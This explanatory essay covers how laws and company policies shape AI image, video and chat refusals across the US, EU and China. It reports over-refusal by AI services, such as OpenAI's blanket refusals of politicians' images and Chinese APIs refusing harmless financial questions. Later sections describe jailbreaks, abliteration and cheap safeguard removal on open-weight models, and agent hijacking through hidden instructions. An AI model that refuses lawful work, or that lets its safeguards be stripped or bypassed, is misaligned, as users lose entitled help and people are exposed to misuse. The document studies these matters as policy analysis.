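Most American states regulate election deepfakes, but their laws target the people who spread them and give generator companies little reason to refuse requests. OpenAI nevertheless refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians in the month before the 2024 presidential election. It later relaxed that policy, while more states were passing laws. State laws on copied faces and voices can affect generator companies more directly, since Tennessee's applies to some toolmakers as well as users.

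### Warnings and bans in 31 states

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). Of these, 28 require a disclosure and usually allow a fake that carries the right warning. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban certain fakes even with a warning. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon as a fourth. Many of the laws apply only for a set period before the vote, most often 90 days but 30 in Texas.

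Louisiana's law of June 2026 requires a clear warning on certain ads that use AI to depict a candidate falsely. It excludes candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require a warning on a fabricated confession by someone running for Congress. Violators who damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters can face up to two years in prison.

In Maryland, adding a warning to the fake confession wouldn't make it lawful. But prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly or recklessly and with an intent such as influencing how people vote. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. Misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically count as harm.

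Campaigns often leave the warnings out. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle, and about seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Some of those ads didn't need one, because the count includes uses that deceive nobody. Warnings also have a limited effect when people see them. The Kansas Press Association describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it.

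### California's AB 2839 and the First Amendment

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued within minutes.

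AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, during a period that could run from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. It covered realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer.

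Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 after two weeks and ruled against all of it in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law failed strict scrutiny because it wasn't the least restrictive way to serve that interest.

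Mendez objected partly because a fake that made a candidate look corrupt could break the law, while one that made the same candidate look heroic couldn't. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which American courts rarely allow. The law also let candidates post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, while other people faced stricter rules.

He thought the state had less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to false speech that interferes with voters, or to plainly false statements about when and where to vote. It could also have let only the injured candidate sue, or relied on defamation law and fact-checking. He cited Grok as one example of fact-checking that already worked at scale.

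Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who watches it. A clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please supporters and alienate everyone else. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position. A company that tried to build a filter based on the law would have had the same difficulty, since its model would need to predict how voters would react to a video that didn't exist yet.

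The disclaimer requirement for satire failed as well. At the required size, the disclaimer would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), attributes the defeat of California's and Hawaii's laws to their lack of a satire exemption. That is only part of the reason in California, where exempting satire without requiring a label would still have left the law's viewpoint discrimination and vague standard of harm.

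The injunction protects only the three plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. The state or a viewer could still sue others, but those defendants could cite the ruling, and few people would want to base a lawsuit on a statute that a federal judge has found unconstitutional in its entirety.

A federal judge in Hawaii reached a similar result in January 2026, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. Hawaii's law covered people who distributed deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). California still has a narrower disclosure law, AB 2355. It requires political committees to disclose in their ads when AI generated or substantially altered them,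 according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 required large platforms to provide a way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the content within 72 hours if the law covered it. A platform could face a lawsuit for leaving a fake online but not for removing a genuine video.

Mendez struck this law down on a different ground. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests entirely on Section 230, which protects platforms that publish users' posts. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, and Mendez considered labelling a post similar to editing it. He therefore didn't rule on the free-speech claims against AB 2655. The judgment covers X and the video platform Rumble, and California separately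 agreed not to enforce the law against other services that Section 230 protects.

California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers. In the briefs, which concern AB 2655, the state argues that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice about the content it covers. X replies that someone must still decide whether a video is deceptive, harmful or satirical to know whether the law covers it. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Kohls, Rumble and others also argue that the law violates the First Amendment. In July 2026, MultiState still listed the California laws as blocked.

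X's argument seems stronger here, because a platform required to remove every deceptive video still needs its staff to judge which videos are deceptive. But a win for X wouldn't necessarily help the owner of a generator, because a generator makes the videos itself.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived legal challenges so far, mostly because of who sued and when. Since 2023, the law has made it a crime to disseminate a realistic deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offender must know, or have reason to know, that it is fake. Amendments in 2024 extended the law to the periods before party conventions and after absentee voting starts. A state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

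Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal to block the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court found that Kohls had no right to sue, because he labels his videos as parody and no reasonable viewer would mistake a labelled parody for a real recording. Franson could sue, but she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to challenge it. The judges didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

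The ruling makes Minnesota's ban narrower than its wording suggests. A clear "parody" label protects the person who adds it, but anyone who reposts the clip without the label risks violating the ban. A "made with AI" notice may not protect a fake if people could still believe it shows something the candidate really did. Kohls's part of the Minnesota appeal ended because he had labeled his work voluntarily, whereas California's labeling requirement counted against that state's law.

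In support of the ban, the state submitted a declaration from a Stanford professor who argued that free speech alone couldn't counteract deepfakes. He had used ChatGPT to help write it, and it cited research that didn't exist. The district judge excluded the declaration, as Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) describes. Kohls and Franson's case is now on hold for possible coordination with one that X brought in 2025.

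X has had no more success. In July 2025 the judge paused its constitutional claims but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she denied X an early win because it hadn't shown that the law could harm it, as Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports. X then amended its complaint, and the attorney general has asked her to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The ban remains in force, and no court has ruled on its main weakness.

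### Why these laws rarely reach the generator

A user might ask for a video of a candidate for governor admitting to taking a bribe. Under Minnesota's law, whether anyone commits a crime depends on whether the user shares the video, when and why they share it, whether the candidate agreed, and whether the clip would fool people. The generator's owner can judge only the last of these when the request comes in. The user may be writing a sketch, training election staff to spot fakes, or planning to post the clip the night before the vote.

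The laws also target people other than the makers of AI generators. In most states, a candidate sues whoever paid for the ad, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, and platforms are usually exempt. Maryland's ban covers creating a fake, but its intent requirement fits the user far better than a company whose software answers millions of requests. Colorado comes closer to regulating the generator by requiring an ad's metadata to name the program that made it and give the date and time. A generator could help by writing this information into the file, but this too would be marking content rather than refusing to make it.

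Developers still have some reason to be cautious. The lawyer Shapanka warns in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers have to deal with outdated rules written for other problems. A developer that builds custom videos for a campaign would face much more legal risk than one that offers a general tool, because it would know the videos' purpose and timing.

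A state could try to close the gap by ordering generators to refuse fake videos of candidates. Such a law would probably fail under Mendez's reasoning, because it would restrict political speech by subject before anyone had been deceived. A ban on generating false voting dates or polling places would be more likely to survive and easier to build into a filter, since software can check a date against the official calendar but has no similar way to check whether a joke is unfair to a candidate.

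Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, likewise favour laws against narrow kinds of deception. They argue that a law tied to a particular technology soon becomes outdated or covers ordinary editing. They also report that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of fraud. In California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter real footage of ballot counting, which a law or filter limited to candidates' faces would not cover.

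### Refusals that no election law required

OpenAI's refusals in 2024 went well beyond any of these statutes. After the election, the company reported that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests in the month before the vote for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. The policy covered real people in general, so the count could include requests for a friendly drawing of Biden on a birthday card as well as for a fake arrest photo. OpenAI didn't say how many of the requests were deceptive, or how many got through.

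A March 2024 test gives some idea of what the policy blocked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 election prompts on each of four image generators, and 41% of the attempts produced what it classed as election disinformation. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, but were less reliable with prompts for fake evidence about the voting itself, such as discarded ballots. Such prompts are harder to filter than candidates' names, which are easy to list, because a photo of a box of ballots is deceptive only when someone makes a false claim about it.

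Other companies made different choices under the same laws. Midjourney blocked pictures of Biden and Trump for part of 2024. xAI's Grok readily produced realistic images of Trump and Harris after it gained an image generator that August. The First Amendment restricts governments, so OpenAI is free to refuse a picture that California can't ban, and xAI is free to supply it.

In March 2025 OpenAI lifted its general ban on pictures of adult public figures. Its new GPT-4o image generator would depict them unless they opted out, but kept separate limits on harmful content such as sexual deepfakes. OpenAI described the change as a shift from blanket refusals to preventing specific harms. The later ChatGPT Images 2.5 also seems fairly permissive about politics, since it blocked few of the political prompts in OpenAI's own tests.

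OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They also prohibit political campaigning and election interference. Much like the state laws, these rules depend on what the user does with the picture, so a model can't fully enforce them from the prompt alone.

OpenAI was stricter with video than with still images. When it launched Sora 2, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had agreed to appear. This may be because a fake video with a matching voice is more convincing than a still picture. State election laws don't account for the difference, since they generally treat images, audio and video alike.

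The timing also makes state law an unlikely cause of OpenAI's refusals. Most of the 31 states passed their laws in 2024 or later, so legal pressure was growing when the company relaxed its rule on images. Bad publicity before a presidential election better explains the strict policy of 2024, and complaints about over-refusal plausibly explain the later loosening.

### The ELVIS Act and other likeness laws

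Likeness laws protect the person copied, even when no election is involved and nobody believes the copy is real. Tennessee passed the best-known one for AI, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in March 2024, and it took effect that July. The act added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, and it covers a simulated voice if listeners can readily identify whose it is.

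The Act allows claims against people who use someone's identity commercially without permission and people who knowingly make an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public. It also allows claims against anyone who distributes a tool or service "the primary purpose or function of which" is producing a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An app that offers songs in the voices of famous singers without their consent fits that description well.

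Like California's law on deepfake pornography services, the Act depends on a tool's primary purpose. A general video generator mostly falls outside it, because people also use it for things like animal videos and product demonstrations. Voice-cloning services are harder to classify. Their whole business is copying particular voices, but a service can argue that its main function is copying them with permission. That argument is much more convincing if the service checks for permission and refuses when there is none. The Act therefore gives a specialised company a good reason to build refusals, and much more reason than it gives a general one.

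Several other states have likeness laws that deal with AI. WashU Law lists examples in California, Illinois, Montana, New York and Utah, and they do quite different things:

- California's AB 1836 lets the heirs of a dead performer or other celebrity sue over an unauthorised digital replica in a film or recording, with exceptions that include satire and news.
- California's AB 2602 and a similar New York law protect performers from contracts that vaguely sign away the right to replace them with a replica. They affect studios more than generators.
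- Montana treats a person's name, voice and likeness as a kind of property. A candidate there could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a stolen trademark, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

Older laws can also apply to AI companies. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the voice generator Lovo for selling clones of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed many of their claims but allowed those under the state's long-standing civil rights law to proceed. Because Lovo itself had offered the voices, the actors didn't have to hold it responsible for a user's actions.

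Congress has considered a national version, the NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance and require platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a notice. It would also cover products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

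### What changed in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing the videos it made. To appear in one, a person recorded a short video and read out some numbers, which let OpenAI check their identity and copy their face and voice. They could then choose who else could use the copy, and could withdraw it later. OpenAI called this feature "cameo". ByteDance later adopted a similar check for Seedance 2.0.

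OpenAI's consent rule exempted dead historical figures. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. shouting, stealing and making monkey noises during his most famous speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams. On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused videos of King. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately control how a likeness is used. It let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same treatment.

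The rule for living people also failed when users generated videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. Cranston took the matter to the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and leading talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The statement doesn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retrained the model or only added names to a filter.

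| Change to Sora 2 | What came before it | Did a law or court require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse living people who haven't opted in | Company policy at launch | No general rule did |
| Refuse videos of King | Complaints from the estate and family | No order, though the estate may have had a claim |
| Apply the opt-in rule more strictly | Complaints from Cranston, the union and agencies | No order, but likeness claims were possible |
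| Let copyright owners decide how users may use their characters | Objections from studios and other owners | No order, but a serious risk of copyright suits |
| Rename the "cameo" feature | A trademark suit by the company Cameo | Yes, a federal court order in November 2025 |

A court ordered only one of the changes in the table, which was to the name of a feature and had no effect on what Sora refused. But the law also had some bearing on the changes made under pressure. In 1982 King's estate won a case in Georgia's highest court over unauthorised plastic busts of him, which established that in Georgia a right of publicity can continue after a person's death. OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that his heirs were willing to sue. The company's concession to the family therefore looks like a response to both bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit, and the public record doesn't show which mattered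 more.

All the parties to the agreement with Cranston, including OpenAI, also used it to endorse the NO FAKES Act. The bill's liability for tools would fall mostly on specialised cloning products, while general generators like OpenAI's would mainly risk liability for the videos they hosted.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the app shut down the following month. Press reports attributed the decision to computing costs and a shift towards business products. Sora's refusals therefore lasted only about half a year, too short to show whether the opt-in rule would have remained in place through an election.

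### Satirists and the people they imitate

The case for allowing realistic satire is strongest when the target holds power. Imitating a politician's voice is an old form of ridicule, and a closer imitation often makes a better joke. If politicians could block any clip they hadn't approved, they would allow only the flattering ones. A company's opt-out list can have this effect without any law. A senator who asked a court to ban a parody would probably lose, but a generator that honours opt-outs might refuse to make it.

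People whose faces or voices have been copied reply that deception is only part of the harm. Nobody believed that King had made monkey noises, and a label would not have helped his family. American defamation law generally doesn't protect the dead, so relatives can't rely on it. Performers also object to lost income, because a studio that can generate Cranston's voice has less reason to hire him. Corrections and fact-checks, which Mendez preferred for election fakes, don't restore lost work.

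These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because most of the satire cases concern politicians, while most of the strongest consent claims come from performers and private people. The ELVIS Act reflects this by exempting satire, parody, news and commentary to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A generator's filter can recognise Cranston's name quite reliably, but it has trouble distinguishing a video that mocks a famous actor from one that merely replaces him, because that requires interpreting the joke. Requiring consent from everyone depicted is easier, but it mainly disadvantages satirists.

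### The resignation video

No state election law is likely to require a generator to refuse a realistic video of a sitting head of government announcing a resignation. The laws hardly apply to a video of a foreign prime minister. If the video shows an American president running for re-election, a user could break Minnesota's law by posting a convincing version shortly before the vote with the intent to influence the result. The Eighth Circuit's reading of that law would protect a user who posts the video with a clear parody label. Many other states would require at most a disclosure from the user.

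The likeness laws add little, because a general video generator isn't primarily a tool for making unauthorised copies of faces or voices, and a satirical resignation has strong First Amendment protection even in Tennessee. The user could still be sued for defamation or fraud, for instance if the video were part of a scheme to move share prices.

Sora 2 would have refused the request anyway unless the leader had recorded a cameo and allowed others to use it. OpenAI's image generators might produce a still picture of the same scene, depending on the wording and whether the leader had opted out.

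## What happens to refusals when a model crosses a border

China's content rules don't apply to a chatbot offered only in Germany. But if a German company builds that chatbot on a downloaded Chinese model, the chatbot may still avoid questions about Tiananmen Square, because the model learned to do so during its training in China. Conversely, a law can cover a foreign app that officials can't easily stop.

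### Whom each law binds abroad

Of these rules, the EU's AI Act has the widest territorial reach. Under Article 2, it binds any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also binds foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. An advertising agency in Seoul that generates a deepfake for a campaign in Paris would have to label it. A recital limits this second rule to output intended for use in the EU, so the Act probably doesn't cover a clip made for Korean viewers, even if someone in Paris finds it online.

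Foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open source and poses no systemic risk. This gives regulators someone to contact, but the operator of a small undressing app can still ignore their letters. That is one reason for regulators to question the app stores as well.

According to AGORA's copy, China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that foreign companies serving only users outside China need not comply. The same should hold for a Chinese company's service offered only abroad. Selling access through a programming interface (API) counts as a service under Article 22, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an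 article on the news site anoni.net, found no provision specifically on publishing model weights.

Under Article 20, if a foreign service available in mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC must have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China and began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024, so it hasn't had to adapt its refusals to Chinese law.

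Chinese law doesn't seem to require models to refuse political requests abroad. China's safety standard encourages companies to train restrictions into the weights, and companies most likely export the refusals because a separate foreign version would take more work. People in China could also download that version.

A US state can sue a foreign company that has deliberately directed its business at people in the state, for instance by selling them subscriptions. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites on behalf of the people of California. Some of the operators were in Estonia. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or no longer available in California, according to the city attorney's office. Collecting a fine is harder, because foreign courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. California's AB 621 partly gets around this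 by pressuring the companies, many of them American, that keep such sites running.

### Filters stay behind

Whether a model answers a question can depend on the service used to reach it. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about the annual reports of companies around the world. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When Spörer sent the same 20 requests through a third-party service, Kimi answered all of them.

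Eight of the refused questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two were about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those refusals look like plain errors.

DeepSeek's own service also refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai with each of the three DeepSeek models tested. Such refusals were rare overall. Only 18 remained in the final data from 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, and models from elsewhere refused nothing. But the refusals could still keep an analyst from getting Kweichow Moutai's revenue growth through DeepSeek's service.

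### Refusals in the weights travel

Restrictions in the weights are harder to leave behind. Ko cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions persist across languages and pass to distilled models, which are trained on its answers. Someone can therefore encounter these restrictions without choosing a Chinese model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned.

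The refusals a model keeps abroad vary by model and by language. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A user writing in Chinese in Singapore may therefore encounter restrictions that a user writing in English in Shanghai doesn't.

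### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of their committees' seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The model's trained behaviour carries over into those products.

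Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families and might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

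The same model's political restrictions matter more in a news app or a tutoring service than in Airbnb's assistant, because most Airbnb guests presumably never ask it about the Communist Party. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has had more than three billion downloads and doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

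The House committees want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, one of 12 recommendations reported by Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, for the news site The Record. Such a bar would depend on a model's origin, not on what it refuses. It might still cover a Qwen model retrained to answer every political question, but might not cover an American model trained on Qwen's answers. The committees also propose an AI bill of materials, which could help buyers trace such links if it lists the models that supplied training data.

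Beijing may also restrict the supply of open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi called in July 2026 for both open source and "security and controllability", and argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

### Removing the political refusals

Because the weights are public, other companies can try to edit the restrictions out. In October 2026, Interpretic AI released a modified Qwen3.8-27B. It tested both versions in Chinese on Pan and Xu's questions. Another model classified 98 of the original's 113 answers to politically sensitive questions as censored (86.7%), compared with four of the modified version's (3.5%). Another company, Hirundo, retrained a Qwen coding model. On Hirundo's own 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

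Both companies measured their own products, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication by 1 November. Interpretic doesn't name the model it used as a judge, and it warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

A model can stop refusing and still give the official account. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) studied abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signal a model relies on when it refuses. Abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that depended on whether the question used simplified or traditional Chinese characters.

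Abliteration can also weaken refusals that the new owner wants to keep, such as refusals of requests about weapons. A narrower edit may avoid this, but a developer would need to test the edited model on harmful requests as well as political ones before releasing it.

### Refusals of other harms

The refusals that most countries want may hold up less well than others. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

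A foreign company that downloaded that model would have received both its political framing and its weak protection against criminal use. Newer Chinese models may do better. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, though less robust than closed American ones. In hijacking, hidden instructions make an AI agent act against its user. Resisting this is a different skill from refusing a criminal's request, so the two results can't be compared directly.

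A model that avoids political topics can also appear to be refusing for safety reasons. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that Chinese-developed models complied less often than most Western ones. It also tested the models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the statement that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political topics, but the paper attributes part of the apparent caution of two Chinese labs' models to political censorship.

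People who download a model may be able to remove even strong refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A law that relies on trained refusals will therefore protect people better from casual misuse than from determined attackers.

### Three designs for a service sold in many countries

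A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more choice than one that publishes the weights. It can refuse everywhere what any of its markets bans, refuse only what all of them ban, or apply a common set of refusals everywhere and vary the rest by location.

| Design | Undress a named adult classmate | Video of a head of government resigning | Poster for a petition in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
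| Refuse what any market bans | Refuse everywhere | Refuse everywhere, because of China's ban on fake news | Probably refuse everywhere, if the company reads China's rules cautiously |
| Refuse only what all markets ban | Possibly allow, since some US laws punish only sharing | Allow everywhere, including China | Allow everywhere |
| Common core plus local rules | Refuse everywhere, if it is in the core | Refuse in China, mark in the EU, allow in most US states | Allow outside China, possibly refuse inside it |

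The simplest way for a company to stay within the law is to refuse whatever any market bans, but this lets the strictest government decide what users everywhere may ask for. Abbas and colleagues count 282 instruments in force on harmful online information. Many of them don't ban content, but a company that followed every ban among them would refuse much lawful work. Refusals trained into a model's weights would also remain after the laws behind them ended, and governments or courts have already repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34 such measures.

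No large service appears to follow every country's bans at once. DeepSeek comes closest, but with only one country's bans. Its own API applied a political filter to English questions from a researcher in Switzerland. The result was both over-refusal and exported censorship, because he couldn't get financial facts that are lawful almost everywhere.

A model's refusals abroad don't always originate in law. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes research in which major American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi but readily criticised democratic ones. The summary attributes this difference to training data and safety mechanisms.

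Refusing only what every market bans would minimize over-refusal and exported censorship, but the company would break the law in any market that bans more. It would still block sexual images of children, but it would allow the resignation video in China, and it might allow a fake nude of an adult in the EU if one American state let users make it privately. No major commercial service seems to work this way, and it is hard to see how one could without leaving its stricter markets.

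A company can combine a common core with local rules, so that users in each country get roughly what the law there allows. xAI announced that Grok would block some edits by location, though gaps in its other products showed how easily such a system fails. A company can also use a different model in a particular country. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI on iPhones sold in China, which lets Apple leave compliance with Chinese content rules largely to a Chinese supplier.

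To apply local rules, the company has to know where the user is. A user can choose the more permissive list with a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from elsewhere. Language is a poor substitute for location, as CAISI's results for Kimi show. The company also has to test every version after each update, which is expensive if it operates in 50 countries.

The strongest objection to local switches is that they make it easier for governments to censor at home, even though they limit the spread of that censorship abroad. A company may resist a small government's demand to block its opponents if that means blocking them worldwide. Once the service has a separate list for every country, adding a name takes almost no work and users elsewhere won't notice.

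Despite that drawback, local switches seem the best of the three for content on which democracies disagree, such as political deepfakes. The core refusals work better in the model's weights, since every copy starts with them, and the local rules in filters, which the company can remove when a law changes.

### Can one file carry every mark?

Marking rules are easier to reconcile because a file can carry several marks at once. China's GB 45438-2025 requires a metadata field, and the EU code calls for signed metadata and a watermark. C2PA is one technical format for the signed metadata.

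| Part | Way to satisfy both China's standard and the EU code | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Write China's "AIGC" field, then add a signed C2PA record | Later changes to the file can break the match with the signature |
| Watermark | Add the one that the EU code requires | None from China, which encourages watermarks |
| Visible label | Use the larger size and the more frequent display | The wording must suit both audiences |

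A generator that adds both the Chinese metadata field and a C2PA record should write the Chinese field first and sign the C2PA record afterwards. The record contains a digitally signed hash, a short code calculated from the rest of the file. When a Chinese platform later adds its own name to the field, as the Chinese standard provides for, the hash no longer matches, and software may warn that someone has altered the file although the picture is the same. The platform could avoid this by signing a new record that refers to the old one, which C2PA allows but the Chinese standard doesn't require.

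A visible label could read "AI生成", meaning "AI-generated". It contains the letters "AI", as specified in the EU code, though a European audience might also need a word in its own language.

Privacy is a more serious difference, because the item number in China's metadata can be used to identify a user, which the European Commission doesn't want marks to allow. A company could use a random number and keep the records linking it to a user only for its Chinese service. One file can probably satisfy both sets of rules when it is generated, but neither regulator appears to have approved a shared format. The EU code also calls for a public detector, which has to be provided separately from the file.

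### Testing for images that nobody may make

Sexual images of children are the harm countries agree on most, but shared tests for them are harder to arrange because a tester who gets past the safeguards has made an illegal image.

US federal law has no general exception for this kind of testing. It covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, and it punishes production as well as possession. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence might help someone who comes across an image by accident, but a developer running a thousand prompts can't rely on it.

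Developers can test the text filter without making an image by disconnecting the image model and checking whether the filter blocks the request. They can also remove sexual content from the training data, or keep it apart from pictures of children, to make the model less able to combine them. But neither method shows what the complete system would do when a user gets past the filter.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict conditions, including for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorised testers could fully test the finished product, but a British authorisation wouldn't protect a colleague in California who received the images. Testers could share failure rates and descriptions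 of the weaknesses instead.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill in the US Congress, would as introduced give developers limited protection from liability when they screen training data for child abuse images under voluntary federal guidance. That could make models less capable of producing such images, but it wouldn't authorise anyone to try to generate them. The EU's ban, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves it to national law whether testers have a defence, so anyone running a joint European test would need to check the law in each country involved.

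Governments find it easier to cooperate on tests that produce no illegal content. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 showed that allies can publish results within days. CAISI's results include a benchmark of how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, on which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2. Governments could also share tests for over-refusal, since anyone may lawfully ask a model for a petition poster.

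### Do international texts name content harms?

The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations should set up a system for managing AI, including how they identify and treat risks. It does not list images or texts that a generator must refuse, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the resignation video. ISO has also taken up C2PA's specification as a draft standard. That specification covers how to record a file's origin and does not restrict what the file contains.

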